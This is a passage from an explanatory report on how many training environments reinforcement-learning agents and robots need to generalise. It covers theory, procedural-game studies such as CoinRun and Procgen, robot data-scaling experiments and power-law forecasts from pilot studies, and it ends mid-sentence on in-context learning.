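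The number of environments that Chen and colleagues' iterative feature matching algorithm needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. Going from a thousand spurious features to a million only about doubles the requirement. They prove that ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation can both still fail in the same model when there are no more environments than spurious features, so the improvement comes from the algorithm as well as the model's assumptions.

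They also mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under their assumption, but they call it extremely brittle because it relies so heavily on the exact model. So a small number from a theorem is only as believable as the theorem's assumptions. Kitchens from the same housing estate, for example, may not vary randomly enough for this theorem to apply.

### When the agent has to act

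Small differences between environments can add up over an episode, because each decision an agent makes affects what it faces next. Suppose an episode lasts H steps and its total reward is between 0 and 1. If the reward at each step differs between two environments by at most r, and the probabilities of the next state by at most t, the simulation lemma guarantees that any policy's performance in the two differs by at most H(r + t). In an episode of 100 steps, r + t = 0.0005 gives a difference of at most 0.05, so training in one environment may be enough. If r + t is 0.01, the limit is 1, which the difference could not exceed anyway.

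*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) constructs sets of environments in which the number of trials needed to find a policy that does nearly as well on average as the best simple one grows exponentially with the episode length, H, or the number of dimensions used to describe states and actions, whichever is smaller. This happens even though the environments in each set have the same states and actions, their rewards differ by about 1/H per step, a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, and an efficient algorithm can solve each one separately.

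The policy that works in every environment can be hard to find because it can be hidden among all the possible sequences of actions. With two actions and 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences. More environments would not help, because the proof already assumes that the algorithm can draw as many as it likes, and counts only what it does inside them.

The problem becomes manageable if the shared policy is close to optimal from every state, not only from the start. For a household robot, this means that the right response to a dropped fork or a half-open drawer is about the same in every home. Malik and colleagues give an algorithm for this case, on the further assumptions that actions have the same definite effects in every environment and that the algorithm can estimate the best reward still obtainable from any state. At each step of the episode, it samples

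(H²/ε²) · ln(2H|A|/δ)

environments, where |A| is the number of actions. For ten steps, four actions, and ε and δ at 0.05, this comes to about 295,000 environments per step, or nearly three million in all. The requirement grows polynomially rather than exponentially, but it is still far too large to guide a company's recruitment of homes. Malik and colleagues themselves describe the result as several steps removed from practice.

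A limited number of environments also changes what the best policy is. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it may misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, looking through the windows would have been the better policy, although it was worse in every training zoo.

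The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has trained on too few maps to determine how to read a new one, so the otters' location is in effect partly hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. Each episode takes place in one of the possible worlds that fit the training data, drawn according to its probability, and the agent cannot observe which. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average reward in this problem equals its expected reward in use. The best policy may therefore gather information or hedge, even when neither is useful in the training environments.

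Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. An agent had to keep guessing the type of garment until it was right, losing a point for each mistake. Standard training produced an agent that kept repeating the same wrong answer, because its first answer had always been right in training. Versions that guessed at random after a mistake, or tried the next most likely answer, did as well in training and better on new pictures. A robot that tries another handle when the first one doesn't open the cupboard could likewise need fewer training kitchens than one that keeps pulling the first. Ghosh and colleagues also report significant gains on several Procgen games from a method that trains a group of policies to allow for this uncertainty.

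### What robustness requires an agent to learn

Another line of theory concerns what an agent must have learned if it already copes with many changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe a task by a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. A shift is an intervention on that model, such as someone moving the sink away from the window. They prove that if an agent knows which shift has happened and chooses the best action under a sufficiently wide range of shifts, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its reward. If its choices are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate.

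The proof uses the points at which the agent switches actions. As one shift gradually becomes more likely than another, the best action changes at a particular probability, and that probability gives information about how the variables affect the reward. The theorem excludes some degenerate cases and applies only to decisions that affect the reward without changing the other variables, so it doesn't directly cover a robot that moves objects around a kitchen.

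*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act over many steps. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in an environment, its policy contains a model of how actions change that environment. The model that can be recovered from the policy is more accurate if the agent fails less often and can handle longer sequences of goals. The theorem covers an agent's ability in one environment that it can fully observe, so it also doesn't establish how many training environments an agent needs.

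Both results limit what a developer can expect from a given set of data. If the sink and the window are together in every training kitchen, a robot that copes when they are apart must be relying on something other than those kitchens, such as its earlier training, its instructions or an assumption built into its design.

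## How many levels agents needed in games and simulated worlds

Agents in video games have needed thousands of environments to generalise, far fewer than the billions that theoretical guarantees can require. After one network trained on 4,000 levels of CoinRun, its score on unseen levels was within two points of its score on the training levels.

### Counting levels exactly

Researchers can measure precisely how many levels an agent needs in games that use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random seed and the same seed always produces the same level. In CoinRun, the program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. A developer can count the seeds used in training to know exactly how many levels the agent has trained on, and can easily generate unseen levels because there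 are about 4.3 billion possible seeds. But using more seeds doesn't vary anything the program keeps fixed, such as the position of CoinRun's coin at the end of the level.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a procedure that later studies have largely followed:

1. Choose L seeds at random to make the training levels.
2. Train a new agent on them, picking one of the levels at random for each episode. The total number of training steps is the same whatever L is.
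3. Stop training, then measure the agent's average score on the training levels and on levels from new seeds.
4. Repeat with larger values of L, using several different training sets of each size, and plot both scores against L.

### CoinRun and the effect of the network

In CoinRun, the training sets ranged from 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent got a new level in every episode. The experimenters ran each experiment five times and trained each agent for 256 million steps. They compared two networks for processing the image, the simple three-layer Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels each network solved.

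| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, unseen levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues concluded that agents using the Nature-CNN network overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and noticeably even with 16,000. Overfitting means learning details of the training levels that don't help elsewhere. A better network, IMPALA-CNN, had about the same gap between training and test performance at 4,000 levels as Nature-CNN had at 16,000. After training on 2,000 levels, it solved about as many unseen levels as Nature-CNN did with an unlimited supply. According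 to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, an unlimited supply meant about 2 million levels in practice, so IMPALA-CNN matched Nature-CNN with about a thousandth as many levels.

The agent with unlimited levels played each level once. In the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels would play each about 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 levels about 125 times. Memorising the right moves for a level helps only if the agent plays that level again, so memorisation helps much more when the training set is small.

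The number of levels needed also depends on regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage a network from fitting the details of its training data. With 500 training levels, agents generalised better when the experimenters penalised large weights in the network, switched off parts of it at random or covered patches of the image with random colours. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped most, though those agents also trained for twice as long. Combining several of the other techniques worked only slightly better than using one.

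Some games need many more levels than others, and it may be hard to guess which. The same study included mazes, up to 25 squares on each side, in which the agent could see only the 9-by-9 patch around it. With IMPALA-CNN and added memory, the gap was still almost 12 points at 16,000 levels and fell to about one point only at 64,000. The mazes look much simpler than CoinRun, but each one needs a different route, and the agent has to remember where it has been.

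### Sixteen games, then several players

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost all the games, agents strongly overfitted to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones. The paper plots a curve for each game without giving a count for each, so 10,000 is better read as a rough upper figure than as what a typical game requires.

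For routine comparisons between algorithms, the same paper recommends 500 levels on the hard setting and 200 on the easy one. On the hard setting, agents begin to generalise at around 500 levels, so neither number is a suitable target for a developer who wants a reliable agent.

Another test removed nearly all the variety. The agent always started at the first level of a fixed sequence and moved on only when it completed a level, and it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when the experimenters put levels in a random order, they found it had learned almost nothing that worked on new ones.

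*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) repeated the level-count experiment in four games for two to eight players. The players gathered apples from a shared supply, steered through traffic, cooked soup together or tried to capture each other's flags. Agents trained on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels until their rewards stopped improving, then played 100 unseen levels. In all four games, the gap between rewards on training levels and unseen levels approached zero at around 1,000 training levels.

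More variety sometimes made agents slightly worse at the levels they had trained on. In the flag game, McKee and colleagues rated teams with Elo, the system used to compare the strength of chess players. On a level that every team had trained on, the rating peaked at 1,245 for teams with 100 training levels and fell to 1,124 for those with 10,000. On unseen levels, the rating kept rising, from 258 with one training level to 1,349 with 1,000 and 1,369 with 10,000.

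The other players can also vary, which a count of levels does not measure. Agents that trained in larger and more varied groups did better at cooking and capturing flags, but no better at gathering apples or steering through traffic. McKee and colleagues also point out that levels can differ in ways that do not affect the agent, so the number of unique levels is only a rough measure of diversity.

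### Generating the games as well as the levels

In XLand, a simulated 3D environment from DeepMind, the program generates the goals as well as the worlds. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one.

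Stooke and colleagues trained their agent on about 700,000 games. It then earned some reward in every held-out evaluation task that a person could solve, and it did well in versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that its training had left out. Earning some reward is a low bar, because the agent gets a point for each time step at which its goal is satisfied, so satisfying it once in a 900-step episode would be enough. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal for any specific task. They also found that drawing training tasks from a fixed distribution did not work, so they adjusted the tasks automatically as the agent improved.

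An agent can't solve some held-out tasks on its first attempt, however many others it has trained on. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also from DeepMind, added rules under which objects vanish or turn into other objects, for example when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube. These rules can be hidden, so that the player has to discover them by experiment. DeepMind therefore trained a new agent to attempt the same task several times, using what it remembered from earlier attempts. On unseen tasks written by hand, it improved within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

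This second version of XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. That number can't be compared with CoinRun's 4,000 levels because it counts every task the program could generate, and any agent sees only a tiny fraction of them. A large count can also come from combining a few parts, as with RoboCasa365's kitchen scenes. In the first XLand, for example, movable objects came in only three colours and four shapes.

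### More varied recordings or more recordings

Agents in these games learned by playing, but many robots learn from recordings that someone else made. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) used Procgen recordings to test the effects of variety and quantity of data separately for this kind of training.

They first raised the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 while keeping the amount of data at one million steps of play. Scores on the training levels hardly changed, while scores on unseen levels rose significantly with every method they tested. They then kept the number of levels at 200 and raised the amount of data from one million steps to ten million. Scores rose slightly on both training and unseen levels, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

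The result agrees with the trial of π0.5, in which the same amount of data worked better when it came from more homes. But variety may not explain the whole difference, because the recordings came from agents that had trained on the corresponding number of levels. The more varied recordings therefore also had different demonstrators, whose habits may have been easier to generalise from. A million steps over 100,000 levels is also only ten steps per level, less than a typical episode, so the largest set probably didn't include all its levels.

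All the methods that learned from recordings did worse on unseen levels than an agent that learned by playing. The number of levels that is enough for an agent that practises live may therefore be too low for a robot that only imitates demonstrations. Of the recording-based methods Mediratta and colleagues compared, copying the recorded actions generalised best, ahead of more complex algorithms that also used the rewards.

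### When the agent keeps learning

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training continues and the tasks keep changing. The paper introduces Banyan, a grid world where the agent makes a goal object by combining and transforming other objects. The agent sees the whole grid and a description of the goal, but not the recipe. The rules for which objects combine, and what they produce, are the same in every task.

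The experimenters can vary three things independently:

- The layout sets the walls and the starting positions of the objects.
- The topology is the shape of the recipe, including how many stages it has and which of them combine two objects.
- The object assignment determines which objects fill the places in the recipe.

In the first experiment, the agent trained on one set of tasks and then moved to a second set, which contained 10,000 new layouts, 10,000 new object assignments or 256 new topologies. The experimenters measured how far its success rate dropped between the end of the first set and the start of the second. This drop is a generalisation gap, because the agent had not yet trained on the second set. With all three axes and two learning algorithms, the drop came closer to zero as the first set varied more on the axis being tested.

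Topology was also the only kind of variety that clearly improved the agent's success on the first set after training on the second. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent can reuse the same order of steps with a new layout or new objects, whereas a new topology requires a new order. In a second simulator, where the agent pushes objects by bumping into them, the drop was about 95 percentage points with one object assignment and still about 50 with 1,000.

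In the second experiment, the agent worked through ten sets of tasks in a row. The experimenters varied the number of layouts and topologies per set together, from one of each to 256 of each (65,536 combinations). With high variety, the agent again started each new set at about the level it had reached on the previous one, but then improved very little. With 16 layouts and 16 topologies, success at the end of each set rose from about 69% on the first set to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it was 79% on the third set and only 81% on the tenth.

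The agent with the most variety was still learning. Its success on the first set rose from about 77% to 93% over the whole sequence, without any more practice on that set. Seth and colleagues suggest that further training refined what the agent had learned about what all the tasks had in common, at the expense of what was specific to the newest set. They suspect that the features an agent learns early bias what it learns later, but they did not test this.

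Larger networks, a different type of memory and three continual learning methods all failed to restore the improvement. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a simulator of two-dimensional physics. Most of these experiments used only three runs per setting. The experimenters also changed one component at a time, so combining changes might still work.

If a robot's network stays fixed after delivery, only the first experiment applies, and its results support training on as much variety as possible. A company that keeps training its robot on each new batch of customers' homes should also check that the robot improves on the newest batch, not just that it performs well there at first.

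### Repeating the experiment on a new problem

These counts don't carry over to new problems. The gap nearly closed at about 1,000 levels in the multiplayer games, 4,000 in CoinRun with the better network and 64,000 in the mazes. The network's design, not just its size, can also change how many levels an agent needs. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that planning agents generalised significantly better beyond their training tasks when they focused on the parts of the scene relevant to their current intentions.

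The shape of the curve is more consistent. An agent trained on few levels does very well on them and poorly on others. Its score on unseen levels rises by a few points each time the number of training levels doubles, and eventually flattens out. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN gained about five points on unseen levels from each doubling between 500 and 4,000, then less than two from the next. A developer with a simulator can therefore train on 100, 200, 400 levels and so on, using the same network and training method as the final agent. Training one agent on unlimited levels is also worthwhile, because it shows how high the score can go.

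If the training score stays high while the score on unseen levels stalls well below it, the agent is relying on details of its training levels. More data from the same levels will probably not help, and neither will new levels that differ only in ways that don't matter. Longer training can lower the score on unseen tasks. When Mediratta and colleagues trained agents for longer on recordings from WebShop, the agents' scores on the training instructions rose a lot while their scores on new ones began to fall.

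The gap between training and test scores can also shrink because the training score drops. Nature-CNN's gap in CoinRun shrank by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 training levels, and 10 of those points came from doing worse on the training levels. With 16,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN solved about 98% of both training and test levels, so most of Nature-CNN's remaining failures were due to its network. In some Procgen games, the gap was small only because the agent played badly on both training and test levels.

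Even when an agent scores decently and does about as well on unseen levels as on training levels, training on more levels may still improve it. Cobbe and colleagues also tested a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms. Agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on unseen ones. Agents given unlimited levels scored 15.9 on unseen ones after the same amount of training.

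## Forecasting the number of environments from a pilot study

A developer with a simulator can keep doubling the number of training levels until the score on unseen levels stops rising. A company that trains robots in real homes has to recruit each home, so it needs a rough estimate of the total before paying for them all. It can train in a few homes, measure how quickly failures fall as it adds more, and extrapolate the trend.

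### Fitting a line to the failures

A pilot study of this kind has five steps:

1. Collect demonstrations in, say, 32 environments, and keep at least eight others for testing.
2. Train separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 environments, with each set containing all the smaller ones. Give every policy the same total number of demonstrations, and make that total large enough for 32 environments to have a reasonable number each.
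3. Test every policy in the held-out environments, with no further training there.
4. Plot the logarithm of the failure rate against the logarithm of the number of environments, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the failure rate that the company can accept.

A straight line on this plot means that the failure rate follows a power law, in which multiplying the number of environments by a fixed factor multiplies the failure rate by a fixed factor. If F is the failure rate and N the number of environments,

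F = A · N^(−b), or equivalently log F = log A − b · log N.

A is the failure rate that the line gives for a single environment, and b is how steeply the failure rate falls as environments are added. Reaching a target failure rate F takes N = (A/F)^(1/b) environments. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many environments, which is twice as many if b is 1, four times as many if b is 0.5, and 32 times as many if b is 0.2. A small error in b can therefore change the forecast greatly.

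### Thirty-two environments for one skill

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) carried out this procedure with over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. They worked mainly on two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, so they needed the robot only for the tests.

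The experimenters varied the number of objects in one environment, then the number of environments with the same object, and finally both together, using up to 32 environments with a different object in each. In each experiment they trained 21 policies per task, on different numbers of environments or objects and different shares of the demonstrations. For the last two experiments, they tested every policy in eight unseen environments, with five trials in each. A tester who did not know which policy was running gave each step of the task 0 to 3 points. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

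The table shows the scores for the mouse task when both the environment and the object were new. The last column comes from a straight line fitted to the results with all the demonstrations.

| Environment–object pairs in training | Score, all demonstrations (about 110 per pair) | Score, about 450 demonstrations in total | Score according to the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | – | −0.26 |
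| 2 | 0.15 | – | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Spreading about 450 demonstrations over 32 pairs instead of four raised the score from 0.39 to 0.85. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations from the same 32 pairs then raised it only to 0.92. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per pair.

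Using several objects per environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference with 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and using one new object in each. Because every new place also brings a new object, this advice is compatible with the simulated grasping experiments of Korniak and colleagues, in which object variety was important.

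They then tried the recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon, with 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair. In eight unseen environments, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts with the towel and 90% with the charger, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse. Success rates varied between environments. For example, the pouring robot succeeded in every attempt in four of them but in only two of five attempts in another.

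Another group, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), found a similar trend in *RoboPocket*. They collected 1,600 demonstrations of the mouse task across 64 pairs, using a smartphone attached to a gripper. Performance in new conditions improved with the number of pairs, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.88 for the power-law fits.

### The forecast of 1,191 pairs

Lin and colleagues used their fitted line to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, and left the test of this prediction to future work. The published scores are enough to rework it. With F as 1 minus the score, the best straight line through the six results is

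F = 1.263 · N^(−0.683).

Setting F to 0.01 gives N = 126.3^(1/0.683), or about 1,190, which agrees with the published figure.

The results don't lie along a straight line, even though the correlation for this fit is −0.94. For a single pair, the line gives a score below zero, which is impossible. It is 12 to 14 points too high for four and eight pairs, and 4 points too low for 32. Failures fell slowly at first and then faster, partly because a policy that nearly always fails has little room to do worse. The fitted slope of 0.683 lies between the slower early rate and the faster later one.

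The forecast changes a great deal with the choice of points:

| Results used for the line | Pairs needed for a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| All six | 1,191 |
| All except 32 pairs | about 9,800 |
| All except 1 and 2 pairs | about 300 |
| 16 and 32 pairs only | about 140 |
| All six, if 0.005 of the gap can never be closed | about 2,800 |

The towel and charger experiment covered 64 pairs in an afternoon. At that pace, four people would need a little over two afternoons to cover 140 pairs and about 150 afternoons to cover 9,800. The same forecasting method, applied to all six results for the pouring task, gives about 3,200 pairs.

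The last row of the table covers irreducible error, the failures that would remain however many environments the robot trained in. For example, its hand may be too clumsy for some mice, or its camera may not see them clearly. Adding this error, E, to the formula gives F = A · N^(−b) + E. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it exists but left it out because six results are too few to estimate a third number reliably. If E is 0.01 or more, no number of pairs will take the score above 0.99.

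The prediction also extends the line to 37 times the largest number of pairs in the experiment, which is more than five doublings. Extended by just one doubling, a line through the results for 1 to 16 pairs predicts a score of 0.82 for 32 pairs, but the robot scored 0.92. The predicted shortfall from a perfect score was more than twice the real one.

Some of the improvement also came from having more data, because the published line uses all the demonstrations and their total grew with the number of pairs. Between 4 and 32 pairs, the slope is 0.99 with all the demonstrations but 0.68 with the total held at about 450. The second figure may be too low, because 450 demonstrations over 32 pairs is only about 14 per pair, far fewer than the 50 at which scores levelled off. The total in a pilot study should therefore be both constant and large.

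### Controls that train in the test homes

A control can show how much error would remain after adding more training homes. The developer trains an extra policy on the usual data plus demonstrations from the test homes, so those homes are no longer new to it. If this policy still fails in 10% of attempts, unfamiliarity with the homes is not the cause, and recruiting more homes is unlikely to bring the failure rate much below 10%.

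Black and colleagues included such a control in their experiment with π0.5, training versions of the controller on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well in the mock test homes as the control. A line fitted to the results of the first five versions might have predicted further gains beyond 104 locations, but there was little room left for improvement on these tests from adding more.

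The number of homes needed varied with what the robot had to do. In a separate test, the robot had to pick up whichever object a person named. As the number of training locations increased, success rose faster for new objects of familiar kinds than for kinds of object absent from training. A single curve for overall success would hide this difference, so a developer who cares about unfamiliar kinds of object should plot their results separately.

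The controller also did much worse without the rest of its training data, even after training in the test homes. Removing either the recordings of stationary robots in other homes or the laboratory recordings made the robot significantly worse at the household tasks. Removing images and text from the web made no clear difference to those tasks, but made the robot significantly worse at picking up unfamiliar kinds of object. A company that starts from a different controller therefore can't assume that 104 homes will be enough, and should run its own pilot.

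### Sidewalk robots in four countries

The control should be trained on the general data as well as data from the test site, as *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates. The researchers trained small wheeled robots to reach map coordinates using a camera, a satellite position and a compass, without a map of the area. The data came from an online game in which members of the public drive real robots around pavements. After cleaning, there were 4,565 hours of data from 161 locations in 35 countries.

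The experimenters tested the policies on routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, leaving out any training data from within 95 km of a test site. The robots drove a total of 125 km in 120 hours. Each route was divided into segments of 30 to 90 metres. When a robot failed on a segment, an operator drove it to the start of the next.

The experimenters first compared three kinds of policy. One had trained on 3,600 hours from 153 other locations, and another on the same data plus 25 hours from each test site. The third had trained only on the 25 hours from the site where it would drive, and it did worst. In Wuhan, China, it often tried to repeat a route from its training instead of heading for the goal. At the site in Botswana it only drove straight ahead, for reasons the experimenters couldn't determine. Using this third kind of policy as a control would have given a badly misleading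 idea of what was possible.

The policy with no local data completed nearly as many segments as the one with both kinds of data, but it travelled an average of only 64 metres before its first failure, compared with 123 metres. The gap in distance is larger because small differences in completion rate add up over a route. A robot that completes 90% of its segments gets through nine on average before failing, while one that completes 95% gets through 19. The distances are rough, since each policy drove each of the four routes only three times. For three of the four sites, the local data also included the test route, which may have helped the policy with both kinds of data.

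A company should therefore forecast the kind of failure that matters in use. Success per segment is a reasonable measure if a person is standing by to put the robot back on course. If the robot has to finish the whole route alone, the company should forecast success on whole routes.

Suomela and colleagues then trained 21 policies on varying numbers of locations and hours of data per location. More hours from the same locations made hardly any difference, and the benefit seemed to level off by two hours per location. More locations kept helping, with no sign of levelling off at 64. With the total fixed at 128 hours, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law with b = 0.229, so each doubling of locations removed about 15% of failures.

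At this rate, halving the failures takes about four and a third doublings, or roughly 20 times as many locations (19 using the rounded 15%, 21 using the fitted slope). A company with data from 50 neighbourhoods would need about 1,000. Cutting failures to a tenth would take more than 20,000 times as many locations, so no company could do it by adding more of them alone. On the mouse task, the fitted slope implied that 2.8 times as many pairs would halve the failures. The two studies differ in the task, the robot and the quality of the data, and neither shows which difference matters most.

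The curve also dipped below the trend for policies trained on eight locations, because they got stuck driving in circles at the Kenyan site. The problem went away with more locations, and the experimenters suspect that data quality differed between locations. A pilot that stopped at eight would have made adding locations look harmful.

### Robot bodies and simulated worlds

The same method can estimate how many different robot bodies a controller must train with before it can operate a new one. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate about 800,000 simulated robot arms with different joints, proportions and motors. Its controller succeeded in 63.0% of attempts with unseen arms in unseen scenes. The success rate fell to 56.5% when the controller trained on half the arms, and to 36.2% when it trained on an eighth.

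By these figures, each doubling of the number of arms removed about 15 to 17% of failures, much like doubling the number of locations did for the sidewalk robots. If the trend continued, 90% success would take about 150 times as many arms, or well over 100 million. That forecast rests on only three results. They also can't be used to separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, because each arm came with only one or two recordings, so removing arms also removed data.

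A change to the controller's input had a large effect on success with the most unusual arm. The controller receives a description of where each joint is in the camera's view and how it moves. Another policy, trained on the same simulated movements without this description, scored within about five points of the controller on the simulated arms. Both were also tested on a real arm with a gripper that neither had trained with and a shorter reach than almost 99% of the training arms. The controller succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, and the other policy in none. Tests on typical new arms gave little sign of this gap, so a curve based on them would not have predicted it.

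Simulated worlds are easier to produce in large numbers than real homes. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to build simulated copies of a real scene and vary the objects, layout and background. They trained robots to stack cups in 10 to 1,000 of these worlds, with a total of 1,000 demonstrations each time. Success in 100 unseen scenes rose steadily with the number of worlds, even though the largest set averaged one demonstration per world. Adding demonstrations in a fixed set of worlds helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. The same system produced all the variations, however, so the results show how many of its worlds a robot needs to train in to handle others of the same kind, and may not hold for real kitchens.

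### When precision is the limit

A robot sometimes fails because the task demands fine movements, not because the setting is new. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Curse of Precision* by training a simulated robot arm to insert a square peg into a hole. They varied the clearance between peg and hole from 10 mm down to 4 mm, and the number of demonstrations from a few hundred to a few thousand.

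For each clearance, failures fell roughly as a power law with the number of demonstrations, but the slope was much shallower when the fit was tight. Halving the failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations with a clearance of 10 mm, and about 38 times as many with 4 mm. For a fixed success rate, Xu and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations N depends on the clearance P according to

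log N = m/(P − c) + n,

where m and n are fitted constants and c is the tightest clearance the whole system could ever manage. As P gets close to c, the first term grows without limit, and the number of demonstrations grows even faster. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm. Their fitted values give the following requirements for 90% success, taking the logarithms as base 2, which is what makes the paper's two sets of fitted values agree:

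| Clearance | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 2,300 |
| 7 mm | about 12,000 |
| 5 mm | about 300,000 |
| 4 mm | about 28 million |

The larger forecasts are far larger than any training set in the study, so they are not a sensible basis for a budget. A developer who gets such a forecast should probably stop collecting demonstrations and improve the system instead. Xu and colleagues lowered c by adding a camera to the robot's wrist, or by using a better expert to produce the demonstrations.

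A household robot could have the same problem when it loads plates into a dishwasher rack. If it misses the slots as often in its training homes as in new ones, training it in more homes will probably not help. The company should record how often the robot fails at each step in both groups of homes before it decides what to buy.

### Checking a curve before relying on it

The easiest check is to leave out the largest training set, fit the line to the rest and see whether it predicts the missing result. If the forecast is badly wrong one doubling ahead, as it was for the mouse task, it is not a safe guide to five doublings ahead. The developer should also refit the line without the smallest sets. When the estimates range from 140 to 9,800 environments, the company should plan for that range rather than for the 1,191 in the middle.

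Results from small sets of homes depend a lot on which homes are included. The company can train several policies on different groups of four or eight homes, using data it already has, and average their results. It should also test all the policies in the same sessions. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different batches of tests, because the rooms and the objects' starting positions can vary from batch to batch.

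Measuring how closely a policy predicts people's recorded actions in the new homes is faster than running the robot, but it can rank policies in the wrong order. On the pouring task, a policy with only a small part of its image network adjusted during training had a lower prediction error than one with the whole network adjusted (0.0049 compared with 0.006), but it also scored lower on the real robot (0.72 compared with 0.90).

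A curve also applies only to the network and data collection method used to produce it. With the same pouring data from 32 pairs, replacing a large pre-trained image network with a small one lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.66. Without pre-training, the large network scored only 0.03. In a different set of tasks, Fang and colleagues let people see the robot's intended movements on a phone screen and record corrections where it was about to go wrong. This method matched the performance of ordinary demonstrations with as little as half the data. A company that changes its network or its way of collecting data partway through should repeat the pilot.

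None of these checks can detect a difference between the pilot homes and the customers' homes, so a curve from city flats may look straight and still fail to predict how the robot will perform in farmhouses. The test homes should come from the places where the robot will work, even if the training homes don't.

The company can add homes in stages instead of committing to the whole forecast at once. It can pay for one more doubling, from 32 homes to 64, and write down the line's prediction beforehand. If the new result is close, it can refit the line and consider the next doubling. If failures have stopped falling, a control with data from the test homes will show whether more homes could still help.

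## Telling a general method from a store of training tasks

A policy's failure rate in new homes may fall because it has learned a method that works in any home, or because it has memorised so many homes that a new one usually resembles one of them. A policy that relies on memorised homes fails when a customer's home is unlike all of them. Nobody can say exactly what either policy would make a real robot do in a given kitchen, so researchers have studied problems small enough to write both solutions as formulas and check which one a trained network follows.

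### Two formulas for the same prompt

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. They used a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

Each task is a hidden list of numbers, w. Each example in the prompt pairs a list of inputs, x, with a result, y. The result is the sum of each number in w multiplied by the matching number in x, plus random noise. The model has to predict the result for a new x, so it needs to estimate w from the examples. The inputs and the noise are new in every prompt, but during training w always comes from a fixed set of M tasks, which the experimenters drew from a normal distribution.

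The lowest possible error on the training tasks comes from a weighted average of all M of them:

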